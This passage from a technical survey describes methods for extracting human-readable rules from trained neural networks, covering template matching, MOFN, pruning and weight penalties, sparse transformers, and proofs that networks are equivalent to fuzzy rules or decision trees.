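A related method replaces clustering with templates, which are sets of ideal weights that each express a rule exactly. It compares a unit's weights with the templates and picks the closest. The idea comes from work on RuleNet, a network that learns condition-action rules for manipulating strings of symbols. McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky describe RuleNet in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. At several points during training, a program extracts rules from the network, puts them back into it and continues training, a cycle McMillan and colleagues call iterative projection.

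McMillan's templates covered only rules with one or two antecedents and no negation. In 1994, Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, extended the method to M-of-N rules of any length. In their templates, N links have a weight of p or −p, with the minus sign for negated antecedents, and all other links have a weight of zero. If the inputs are 0 and 1 and K antecedents are negated, the threshold is

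(M − K − ½)p

Template matching uses the same weight pattern as KBANN, except that an adjustable scale p replaces the fixed weight ω. It finds the rule nearest to a given set of weights, the reverse of KBANN, which sets the weights from a rule.

The difficulty is the number of possible rules. A rule can use any selection of the inputs, include each one plain or negated, and require any number of them to be true. For k inputs this gives

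2k × 3^(k−1)

possible expressions, or 393,660 for 10 inputs and more than 46 billion for 20.

Alexander and Mozer reduce this number by coding true as +1 and false as −1. The threshold then becomes (2M − N − 1)p, which doesn't depend on how many antecedents are negated. For a given M and N, the closest template therefore uses the N links with the largest absolute weights and gives each the sign it has in the network. This leaves one template for each pair of M and N, or 55 for 10 inputs.

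The sign of the unit's threshold eliminates almost half of these templates. For example, "at least 2 of 4" and "at least 3 of 4" have thresholds of −p and p, so "at least 3 of 4" always fits better if the unit's actual threshold is positive. Fifty of the 55 templates form 25 such pairs, and the program needs only one from each. The other five have a threshold of zero and must be kept, leaving 30. For 20 inputs, 110 remain. This shortcut fails when inputs are coded as 0 and 1, because each change in the number of negations also changes the threshold.

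The program then finds the scale that brings each template closest to the actual weights and threshold. If c stands for 2M − N − 1, the best-fit scale is

p* = (sum of the N chosen weights, ignoring sign, + c × threshold) / (N + c²)

In the new coding, the example unit has weights of 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a threshold of 2. Suppose training had produced the slightly uneven weights 2.2, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.8, with a threshold of 2.1. There are 216 possible expressions for four inputs, but the program needs only six templates:

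| Rule | Best-fit scale p* | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} | 2.00 | 0.5% |
| B and C and D and not E | 1.09 | 23% |
| B and C and D | 1.47 | 25% |
| B and D | 2.10 | 34% |
| At least 2 of {B, C, D} | 2.03 | 38% |
| B | 2.20 | 76% |

The mismatch is the squared distance between the template and the actual values, as a percentage of the sum of the squared actual values. Here the correct rule has by far the lowest mismatch. Alexander and Mozer use the mismatch to judge whether a rule can be trusted, and they also look at the scale, p*. A low p* suggests that the unit operates in the middle of the sigmoid, where it is neither clearly on nor clearly off.

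Simple M-of-N rules can't describe some units, such as the output unit of a small network that computes "either input but not both". In that network, a hidden unit H turns on when both inputs are true, and the output unit turns on when at least one input is true and H is false. The method therefore also includes templates that combine an M-of-N condition with further conditions joined by "and" or "or". These raise the number of templates to 150 for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20.

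Templates are less flexible than MOFN because the nonzero weights in a simple template must all be equal. For the unit with weights of 5.1 and 3.5 and a threshold of 10, the closest simple template is "at least 3 of {B, C, D, E, X, Y, Z}", with a mismatch of about 3%. This rule is wrong for six of the 128 possible input combinations, those in which exactly two of B, C, D and E are true and X, Y and Z are all false. MOFN's three rules are correct for all 128, but the template gives one rule that is easier to remember.

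### Rules that keep their weights

Many of MOFN's rules never reach the simple form "at least M of N". The 1993 paper lists eight extracted rules for the two regions where RNA polymerase binds to a promoter, and five of them are still inequalities with numeric weights. One applies when

10 < 3.0 × (matches among four nucleotides) + 1.8 × (matches among two others)

This amounts to "all four of the first group, or three of them and at least one of the other two", but a reader has to do arithmetic to see it. The first version of the method left such a rule as an inequality if it involved more than one combination of groups. The 1993 version allowed up to five simpler rules instead.

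Alexander and Mozer objected that it was unclear whether these rules were "completely symbolic". They gave the example of a rule from the promoter network that had seven weighted terms, four positive and three negative. They thought such a rule might be too detailed for someone who wanted an abstract description, and might be hard to reason about. They expected MOFN to be more accurate than templates, but noted that it needed more computation and relied heavily on the training examples. They concluded that both methods were useful.

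Towell and Shavlik conceded part of this, writing that the individual rules from subset search were often easier to understand than MOFN's, although MOFN's complete sets were usually easier because they contained far fewer rules. They also noted that biologists already used weight matrices, which score each nucleotide at each position, and that the promoter rules could take a very similar form. A specialist may therefore find a weighted rule easy to read. This argument is weaker in fields without such a convention, and Towell and Shavlik themselves were not completely satisfied with how comprehensible their rules were.

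### The need for a readable starting network

A more serious limitation is that MOFN needs a network that people can understand before training. Towell and Shavlik stated that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. The hidden units in these networks have no names, their weights may not form clusters, and their activations may not stay near 0 or 1. The method therefore did not offer an explanation of the ordinary neural networks most people were using.

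Starting from rules doesn't entirely solve the problem either. If the rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may adapt an existing unit to fill the gap. The unit keeps its name but no longer means the same thing. Extra hidden units can represent new concepts, but these units have no names.

Towell and colleagues tested this second option on splice junctions, where earlier experiments had suggested that the textbook rules lacked some necessary concepts. They added five hidden units with small random weights. Each could see only 20 consecutive nucleotides, and each fed only one output unit. These restrictions made the new units easier to interpret, but three difficulties remained:

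- The units had no names, so the researchers labelled each one with the stretch of DNA it covered.
- The rules contained unnecessary double negatives, because a unit that detects a feature and a unit that detects its absence can serve the network equally well. The researchers reversed the signs of some units' weights to remove them.
- The units did not always settle near 0 or 1, so the researchers sometimes had to steepen the sigmoid gradually during training.

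The resulting rules were short, with no more than six antecedents in the published examples. They were also fairly stable, since 14 of the 20 antecedents in those examples appeared in at least six of the other nine training runs. Extracting rules from unnamed units was thus possible, but only with a specially designed network and some intervention during training.

The evidence that M-of-N rules are useful more widely was also narrow. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that DNA problems often have an M-of-N character, so the method may have been ideally suited to such problems. Both sets of starting rules were too strict, and KBANN worked slightly better when rules were too strict rather than too lenient.

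Towell and Shavlik proposed changing the training to extend the method to ordinary networks. They were considering a technique by Nowlan and Hinton that draws weights into clusters as the network learns. They were also developing a program that would periodically round the weights during training, so that the network would remain readable throughout.

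## Training networks so that rules can be read from them

Other researchers in the 1990s also concluded that training should change before rules are extracted. They argued that ordinary training leaves a network with many unnecessary links, whose small weights complicate every rule, and hidden units whose intermediate activations don't translate into true or false.

The main advantage of penalizing hard-to-translate weights during training is that the other weights can adjust to compensate. The finished network may then convert into rules with little or no loss, whereas MOFN could only partly repair the errors caused by averaging weights after training.

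### Removing unnecessary links

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the cost function. The simplest penalty is proportional to w². It reduces each weight by an amount proportional to its size, so a weight of 4 shrinks by 40 times as much as a weight of 0.1. This is unhelpful for rule extraction, where the aim is to eliminate small weights and keep large ones.

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, combined this penalty with another that levels off:

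penalty for one weight = ε₁ × βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂w²

The first term is close to zero for a tiny weight and close to ε₁ for any large one, so its total over the network roughly counts the links still in use. The slope of the penalty gives the pull towards zero:

pull = 2ε₁βw / (1 + βw²)² + 2ε₂w

*NeuroLinear*, a later system by Setiono and Liu, sets ε₁ to 0.1, ε₂ to 0.001 and β to 10. With these values the pull is about 0.17 on a weight of 0.3 but only 0.008 on a weight of 4. The 20 extra links of −0.3 that produced 77,520 combinations in subset search would therefore shrink towards zero, unless the network needed them to fit the training examples.

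Pruning then removes the weak links. Suppose a link of weight w connects an input to a hidden unit, and a link of weight v connects that hidden unit to an output unit. NeuroRule's hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is S-shaped like the sigmoid but ranges from −1 to 1. Its slope never exceeds 1, so removing the first link changes the hidden activation by at most |w| and the output unit's net input by at most |vw|. The output unit uses a sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds ¼, so the output changes by at most |vw|/4.

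This gives a test for each link. Suppose that the network's outputs are within η₁ of the correct answers, and that η₁ + η₂ is less than 0.5. The program can remove the link if

|vw| ≤ 4η₂

because the output then moves by at most η₂ and stays on the correct side of one half. If η₁ is 0.35 and η₂ is 0.1, for example, a link with w = 0.1 and v = 3 can go, since their product is 0.3 and the limit is 0.4. For a link from a hidden unit to an output unit, the test is |v| ≤ 4η₂. With several output units, a link must pass the test for all of them.

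The program removes every link that passes. If none passes, it removes the input link with the smallest product. It then retrains the remaining weights and repeats the cycle until accuracy falls below a level chosen in advance. The guarantee covers removing one link, but the program often removes many at once, so it still needs to retrain and check accuracy.

### Soft weight-sharing

Weight decay has a single target, zero. Nowlan and Hinton's soft weight-sharing, published in 1992, gives the weights several targets and learns where to put them. It treats the weights as draws from a mixture of Gaussians, or bell curves, and penalizes any weight that the mixture makes improbable. Craven gives the cost function as

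cost = λ × error − Σᵢ log( Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ) )

Here pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of the jth curve at weight wᵢ, πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture, and λ sets the importance of the training error. The penalty pulls a weight w by

Σⱼ rⱼ × (μⱼ − w) / σⱼ²

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the centre and standard deviation of the jth curve, and rⱼ is the probability that w belongs to it. Suppose there are two equally common groups, centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A weight of 3.4 almost certainly belongs to the second group, so the penalty pulls it towards 4 with a force of 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4. A weight of exactly 2 feels equal pulls in both directions. The centres, widths and shares change during training along with the weights.

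Nowlan and Hinton used soft weight-sharing to improve predictions, and Craven saw that the way it clusters weights could make MOFN work on ordinary networks. Standard soft weight-sharing uses one set of curves for the whole network, but MOFN needs clusters among the weights of each unit, so Craven gave every hidden and output unit its own five curves.

Craven tested the method on promoters and on NETtalk, a data set for converting English text into speech sounds. To isolate the effect of soft weight-sharing, he also extracted rules from networks trained without it. These are the NETtalk results, averaged over ten training runs:

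| Training | Accuracy of the rules | Rules | Antecedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| With soft weight-sharing | 83.0% | 17.5 | 616.1 |
| Without it | 83.1% | 16.0 | 724.5 |

Soft weight-sharing left accuracy unchanged and removed about 15% of the antecedents, a statistically significant reduction. But the shorter rules still averaged 35 antecedents each, which is a lot for a reader to take in. On promoters, soft weight-sharing made essentially no difference to accuracy or length, which surprised Craven.

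These results weaken the case for special training. Towell had reported that MOFN didn't find small, accurate sets of rules in conventional networks, but in Craven's tests MOFN did nearly as well without clustered weights as with them.

### Forcing weights to −6, 0 or 6

A stricter method from 1994 fixes the targets in advance. Blasig, in *GDS*, trained networks of tanh units with a penalty that pushes every weight to −6, 0 or 6 and every threshold to −3 or 3:

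penalty for a weight = |w| if |w| is below θ, and |6 − |w|| otherwise

penalty for a threshold = |3 − |threshold||

The penalty pulls a weight towards its target with the same strength at any distance. The cut-off θ determines which target applies. It starts at 1.5, while the initial weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so at first the penalty pushes every weight towards zero. Only a weight that is necessary for the task can grow past the cut-off, after which it usually moves quickly to 6 or −6. The program then lowers θ by 0.5% after every 100 or so training cases, by which time most unnecessary weights have already decayed.

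These numbers keep unit outputs away from intermediate values. If inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and weights are 6 or −6, the weighted sum of the inputs is always a multiple of 6. A threshold of 3 or −3 then leaves the net input at least 3 away from zero, where tanh is above 0.99 or below −0.99. The example unit could have weights of 6, 6, 6 and −6 and a threshold of 3. When exactly three of its four conditions hold, the net input is 12 − 3 = 9 and the unit is on. When only two hold, it is 0 − 3 = −3 and the unit is off. Some rules need a larger threshold, which the network can build from extra inputs that are always on.

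Blasig introduced the penalty gradually. Its weighting starts at zero, so the network first learns the task. The program then raises the weighting by 0.001 whenever the classification error is below a chosen tolerance, and lowers it by 0.001 whenever the error is above that tolerance.

On splice junctions, this training reduced a network of about 5,000 parameters to 61 nonzero weights and three hidden units. Five rules describe the whole network, one for each hidden unit and one for each type of boundary. One hidden unit, for instance, turns on when at least four of the five nucleotides after the junction match GTAXG, where X matches anything. The error rate was 6.75%, against 6.77% for ordinary backpropagation, so making the network readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

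The second task was to predict whether German interest rates would rise or fall over six months. Training reduced 90% of the weights to zero, but the error rate was 25%, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network. Blasig accepted the higher error rate in exchange for a compact network. However, the test set had only about 45 cases, so the difference is roughly two predictions.

### Setiono and Liu's procedure, step by step

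Setiono and Liu, working with Lu on NeuroRule, let each hidden unit keep several activation levels instead of forcing it to be on or off. Their main example uses artificial data about people with nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. A person belongs to Group A in any of these cases:

- age under 40 and salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- age from 40 to 59 and salary from 75,000 to 125,000
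- age 60 or over and salary from 25,000 to 75,000

Everyone else belongs to Group B. Commission is zero for anyone who earns at least 75,000, and the other six attributes are irrelevant. The training set has 1,000 cases, with a 5% random disturbance.

The program divides each numeric attribute into intervals and codes it as a series of binary inputs. For salary, one input turns on at 25,000, another at 50,000, and so on up to 125,000. Including an extra input for the thresholds, the network has 87 inputs, four hidden units and two output units.

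**Training and pruning.** Lu and colleagues report that the network had 386 links, although their formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356. They trained it with the weight-decay penalty and pruned it as long as accuracy on the training cases stayed above 90%. The 17 remaining links connected seven inputs, three hidden units and the two outputs.

**Discretizing the activations.** The program goes through the training cases and records each hidden unit's activation. An activation joins the nearest existing cluster if it lies within a distance ε, and otherwise starts a new cluster. The program then replaces every activation with its cluster's average and checks the network's accuracy. If accuracy has fallen too far, it reduces ε and starts again. Here an ε of 0.6 was small enough:

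| Hidden unit | Inputs left after pruning | Discrete activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 5 | −1, 0.24, 1 |

**Describing the outputs.** The three units have 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of values, few enough to run through the output units one by one. Five of them give Group A, and three rules cover those five:

- Unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at −1.
- Unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 1 and unit 3 is at −1.
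- Unit 1 is at −1, unit 2 is at 0 and unit 3 is at 0.24.

The program next finds the inputs that produce each hidden-unit value in these rules. Unit 2 outputs 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40. Unit 3 outputs −1 either when commission is zero or when salary is at least 25,000 and age is at least 60.

**Combining the rules.** Substituting these conditions into the first rule gives two candidates. One requires a salary below 100,000, no commission and an age below 40. The other requires an age both below 40 and at least 60, so the program can discard it. The same substitution for the other two rules completes the set:

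1. If salary is below 100,000, commission is zero and age is below 40, then Group A.
2. If salary is at least 25,000, commission is above zero and age is at least 60, then Group A.
3. If salary is below 125,000, commission is zero and age is from 40 to 59, then Group A.
4. If salary is from 50,000 to 100,000 and age is below 40, then Group A.
5. Otherwise, Group B.

Since zero commission means a salary of at least 75,000, these rules are equivalent to the original definition. The first rule is unnecessary because the fourth covers the same people. The pruned network was correct on 96.3% of the training cases and 100% of the test cases. Accuracy was probably lower on the training cases because of the random disturbance in the training data.

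For comparison, Lu and colleagues used C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees, and C4.5rules, which turns the trees into rules. On the same data, C4.5rules produced 18 rules, and the tree's test accuracy was 96.0%. But the coding helped NeuroRule, because it had already divided salary and age at the multiples of 25,000 and of ten years where every boundary in the true definition falls. C4.5rules had to find its own boundaries and produced figures such as 98,469.

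Across eight other definitions, the pruned networks had higher test accuracy than C4.5 on three, equalled it on one and were 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points lower on four. These results give little support to the paper's statement that the extracted rules usually make fewer errors than those from decision trees. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) claimed only that the two kinds of rules were comparable. The 90% limit on pruning also kept accuracy down, but a stricter limit would have kept more links and probably produced longer rules.

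### Hidden units with many inputs and data with continuous values

The procedure depends on each hidden unit having few inputs after pruning. When a unit still had too many, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, trained a new network for it, with a hidden layer and one output for each of the unit's discrete activations. The program prunes this network and, if necessary, splits its hidden units in the same way. Lu and colleagues needed this step for a genetic problem with 60 attributes, but not for most of their other problems.

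NeuroLinear removed the need to divide continuous attributes into intervals before training. Setiono and Liu illustrated it with 297 patients from a heart disease data set. Pruning reduced a network with 26 inputs and four hidden units to two hidden units and 10 links. A statistical test then merged neighbouring activation values that didn't help to separate the classes, which left two intervals for the first hidden unit and three for the second. The output rules are short:

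- If unit 2 is in its top interval, then no heart disease.
- If unit 1 is in its lower interval and unit 2 is in its middle one, then no heart disease.
- Otherwise, heart disease.

Unit 1 has only one input left, the patient's sex, and its lower interval means that the patient is a woman. Unit 2 is much harder to describe because its rule compares a weighted sum of seven inputs, five yes-or-no conditions and two continuous measurements, with a numeric limit. The rules correctly classified 86.14% of the training cases and 80.00% of the test cases, the same as the pruned network.

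Setiono and Liu made the weighted sum easier to read by fixing the yes-or-no conditions. For a woman with none of the five, the rules predict no heart disease if

C4 + 21.87 × C10 ≤ 90.07

where C4 and C10 are the two measurements. But the lowest value of C4 in the data is 94, and C10 is never negative, so no patient in the data could meet this condition. The rule simply means that the network predicts heart disease for every such woman, which is hard to see from the formula.

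On five data sets, NeuroLinear was about as accurate as C4.5rules and produced fewer rules. On heart disease, for example, it averaged 5.69 rules, against 12.90 for C4.5rules. Comparing rule counts favors NeuroLinear, though, because one of its conditions can contain many weighted terms, while a C4.5rules condition compares one attribute with one value.

### Whether special training avoids the problem

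Craven objected that these methods don't explain the network that the user wanted to understand. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions to others that fit the training data equally well. Changing a network's training or structure probably changes this bias. If an ordinary network suits a problem best, he wrote, someone who trains a different, readable network instead has "really dodged the issue". He said his own work on soft weight-sharing had this limitation too. He also thought that Setiono and Liu's procedure lacked generality because it made so many assumptions about the network and its training.

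The objection still applies, because Blasig's splice-junction network and the ordinary one could have relied on different features of the DNA despite being equally accurate. The five rules explain only the network with 61 weights.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Lu and colleagues wanted rules about a database and used the network to find them. If the special network predicts well, the user can adopt it instead of the ordinary one. Craven took a similar approach elsewhere in his thesis, with an algorithm that builds small, readable networks directly. Blasig added that if a network can't do the task while keeping the penalty low, the problem may need a different kind of rule. These methods don't help someone who has to explain a network that is already in use.

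### Weight-sparse transformers

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token, or small piece of text, in Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

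The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still perform it well when every other component was fixed at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model used it.

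One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine links, closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. This description is close to a pair of if-then rules, although people wrote it. The researchers studied three circuits in detail, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work.

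Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They concluded that sparse models were unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so Craven's objection is especially strong here.

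They offered two kinds of evidence in reply. The first came from a circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested in a line of code. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. This happened in the sparse model and also in dense models of similar ability, so at least in this case, studying a specially trained network revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

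The second was a direct connection to an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. The training rewarded combinations of sparse and dense layers whose predictions matched the dense model's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, which made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quotation mark where a double one was correct. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These tests show that the bridges can locate individual features in a small dense model, but don't establish that the sparse circuit describes everything the dense model does with those features.

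A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reports tests of single weights in OpenAI's sparse coding model, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the dense models. The result strengthens the case that sparse training produces readable networks, but the individual weights of ordinary networks remain as hard to read as Craven found them.

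## The claim that a trained network already is a set of fuzzy rules

Training a special network for readability does not explain an ordinary one, and M-of-N extraction changes the weights before producing any rules. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, argued that neither step was necessary. They proved that an ordinary trained network computes exactly the same function as a set of fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. They wrote that, with this interpretation, networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes".

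Fuzzy rules allow partial truth, so they can represent sigmoid activations between 0 and 1. When B and C are true, the example unit's activation is 0.88, which a fuzzy rule can keep but a true-or-false rule rounds to 1. The theorem therefore holds even when hidden units are not close to on or off.

### Fuzzy rules and additive systems

A fuzzy condition holds to a degree between 0 and 1. For instance, "the room is hot" might hold to degree 0.1 at 20°C and 0.9 at 30°C. The curve that assigns a degree to each temperature is the condition's membership function.

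Suppose a fan controller has two rules:

- If the room is hot, then the fan speed is 100.
- If the air is humid, then the fan speed is 40.

An additive fuzzy system multiplies each conclusion by the degree to which its condition holds, then adds the results. If "hot" holds to degree 0.9 and "humid" to degree 0.5, the speed is 0.9 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 110. Some fuzzy systems also divide by the sum of the degrees, here 1.4, which gives a weighted average of about 79.

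The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and output units that simply add up their weighted inputs. If the hidden units have activations z₁, z₂ and so on, and their links to an output have weights v₁, v₂ and so on, then

output = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + …

Each term in the network's output sum can be read as a fuzzy rule. The first term, v₁z₁, becomes "if the net input of hidden unit 1 is high, then the output is v₁". The sigmoid is the membership function of "high", so the rule holds to degree z₁, the unit's activation. An additive fuzzy system with these rules computes the same sum as the network. It needs one rule for each pair of a hidden unit and an output unit, so a network with four hidden units and two outputs becomes eight rules.

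This step only renames the parts of the network. The condition in each rule still concerns a weighted sum, and weighted sums are what make hidden units hard to read. The more substantial part of the theorem splits that condition into separate conditions on the individual inputs.

### The interactive-or

Benítez and colleagues joined the separate conditions with an operator they called the interactive-or. For two degrees a and b, it gives

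a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The sigmoid of a sum equals the interactive-or of the sigmoids:

sigmoid(x + y) = sigmoid(x) ∗ sigmoid(y)

The proof is short if each degree is converted into odds, a / (1 − a):

1. If a = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), then 1 − a = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)), so the odds of sigmoid(x) are eˣ.
2. If r = a ∗ b, then 1 − r = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)). The odds of r are therefore the odds of a multiplied by the odds of b.
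3. The odds of sigmoid(x) ∗ sigmoid(y) are thus eˣ × e^y = e^(x+y), which are also the odds of sigmoid(x + y). Two degrees with the same odds are equal.

Since multiplication works in any order and for any number of terms, so does the interactive-or. A hidden unit's activation is the interactive-or of one degree for each input and one for the threshold. For the example unit with B and C true, the calculation is:

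| Part | Contribution to net input | Degree | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is true | 4 | 0.982 | 54.6 |
| C is true | 4 | 0.982 | 54.6 |
| D is false | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E is false | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Threshold | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Whole unit | 2 | 0.88 | 7.39 |

The two false inputs have odds of 1, so they don't affect the product. Multiplying the other three odds gives 7.39, or e², which is equivalent to a degree of 0.88, the same value the sigmoid gave directly.

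The operator can be understood as a way of weighing evidence, where degrees above one half count in favor and degrees below it count against. Two degrees of 0.8 combine to 0.94, two degrees of 0.2 combine to 0.06, and 0.8 and 0.2 combine to 0.5. No everyday connective behaves like this, and neither do the usual fuzzy ones. The usual fuzzy "and" takes the lowest degree, which would be 0.0025 for the example unit, and the usual fuzzy "or" takes the highest, 0.98.

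### Other equivalences and their conditions

An earlier result concerned radial basis function networks, whose hidden units respond most strongly to inputs near a stored point, the unit's centre. The response falls off with distance along a bell curve. With two inputs, centre (c₁, c₂) and width s, it is

e^(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²] / s²) = e^(−(x₁ − c₁)² / s²) × e^(−(x₂ − c₂)² / s²)

The right-hand side is a product of two fuzzy conditions, "x₁ is near c₁" and "x₂ is near c₂". Multiplication is a common fuzzy version of "and", so this rule is much easier to read than one with an interactive-or. Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that the two kinds of system are equivalent under five conditions:

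- There are as many hidden units as rules.
- Each rule concludes with a constant.
- The membership functions within a rule are bell curves of equal width.
- The system multiplies the degrees of a rule's conditions.
- Both systems combine their results in the same way, either as a weighted sum or as a weighted average.

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, found that training can break the equivalence. They converted four rules, which shared four fuzzy sets (two for each input), into a network with four hidden units. Training then moved each unit's centre separately, so converting the network back required eight fuzzy sets. If one of the original sets had meant "hot", the new rules would contain two different definitions of "hot" for the same input. To prevent this, they proposed keeping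 the centres on a grid during training and giving all units on a shared grid line the same width.

Jang replied that the 1993 paper had claimed only that the two systems compute the same outputs, not that they stay matched throughout training. He accepted that sharing fuzzy sets between rules could break the match, and recommended giving each rule its own. The trained network would then still be a set of fuzzy rules, but the same term could mean different things in different rules. KBANN has a similar problem when training changes what a named unit means.

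For standard feedforward networks, Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, proved an equivalence with what they called the all-permutations fuzzy rule base. It has a rule for every combination of high and low hidden units. The principle is easy to see in a network with two hidden units:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Degree of the rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
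| High | High | z₁z₂ | v₁ + v₂ |
| High | Low | z₁(1 − z₂) | v₁ |
| Low | High | (1 − z₁)z₂ | v₂ |
| Low | Low | (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) | 0 |

Multiplying each conclusion by its degree and adding the results gives v₁z₁ + v₂z₂, the network's output. These rules use an ordinary "and", but their number doubles with every hidden unit, so a network with 20 hidden units would need 1,048,576 rules. "High" still refers to a weighted sum of the inputs. Kolman and Margaliot used the equivalence to put knowledge into networks as well as to extract it. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks Using the All-Permutations Fuzzy Rule Base* (2007) demonstrated their approach on a small benchmark, recognizing the digits on an LED display.

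### What the exact match is worth

The rules of Benítez and colleagues have, by construction, perfect fidelity on every possible input. No method described earlier in this report could guarantee this for a network whose units take intermediate values.

However, the theorem holds for any weights, so a network with random weights is as much a set of fuzzy rules as a trained one. The rules are also no shorter than the network, because they contain the same numbers. The logarithm of the odds in the example unit's table gives back each weight. A hidden unit connected to all 228 inputs of the promoter network would produce a rule with 228 conditions and a constant for the threshold. For any one DNA sequence, 171 of those conditions would hold to degree one half, because the nucleotides they refer to are absent.

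Some conditions can also describe impossible inputs. An input with weight w reaches a degree of 0.9 when its value is about 2.2 / w. For a weight of 4, the condition can mean "the input is greater than about 0.55", but for a weight of 1 it means "the input is greater than about 2.2", which is impossible if the input lies between 0 and 1.

In 2002, Castro, Mantas and Benítez addressed this problem in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks by Means of Fuzzy Rules* by rewriting the conditions to fit the actual range of each input. This required a new operator, and they studied its intuitive meaning. They also extended the interpretation to networks with two or more hidden layers. The rewritten conditions are individually more sensible, but an exact translation still has to account for every input that affects the unit.

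Duch (2004), in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons*, called the interactive-or interesting but objected that it did not explain why sigmoids matter or how networks relate to ordinary logic. He also warned that large sets of fuzzy rules are often as opaque as neural networks. He proposed instead using rules that are either true or false and treating the inputs as uncertain.

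Duch's example is a cinema that admits people aged 16 or over, where the staff can only estimate a customer's age. Suppose the estimate is 18 and the staff's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The customer then has an 84% chance of being old enough. A sigmoid of suitable steepness gives 85%, and it never differs from the calculated probability by more than about one percentage point, whatever the estimate. A sigmoid can therefore represent a sharp rule applied to an imprecise measurement.

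The same reading works for the example unit, whose sharp rule is "4B + 4C + 4D − 4E is greater than 6", or "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". If the weighted sum had a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.7, the probability that the rule holds when only B and C are true would be 88%. This interpretation gives the activation a plain meaning and keeps the logical rule visible. It is less natural for data such as DNA sequences, where the inputs are not imprecise measurements, and someone still has to simplify the weighted sum.

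### Rewriting networks as decision trees

A later group of theorems translates networks into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They apply to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), now a common alternative to sigmoid units. A ReLU outputs its net input when that input is positive, in which case the unit is active, and outputs zero otherwise. For any given set of active units, the network's output is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant.

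Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, turned this property into an algorithm:

1. Ask whether the first hidden unit's net input is positive, and make a branch for each answer.
2. Repeat this for every other unit in the layer.
3. On each branch, use the answers to rewrite the next layer's net inputs as weighted sums of the original inputs.
4. Continue through all the layers, then write the network's linear function at the end of each branch.

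Some trained networks can be converted into a decision tree that gives the same output as the network for every input. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this for networks with a single output unit, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an exact conversion for networks that choose a control action.

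Aytekin's simplest example was a network with one input and four hidden units, trained to calculate x² for values from −2.5 to 2.5. It used leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative net inputs instead of setting them to zero. The full tree had 2⁴ = 16 endings, but many were impossible, such as a branch that required x to be below −1.16 and also above 0.32. Removing them left five:

| Range of x | Output of the network |
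|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

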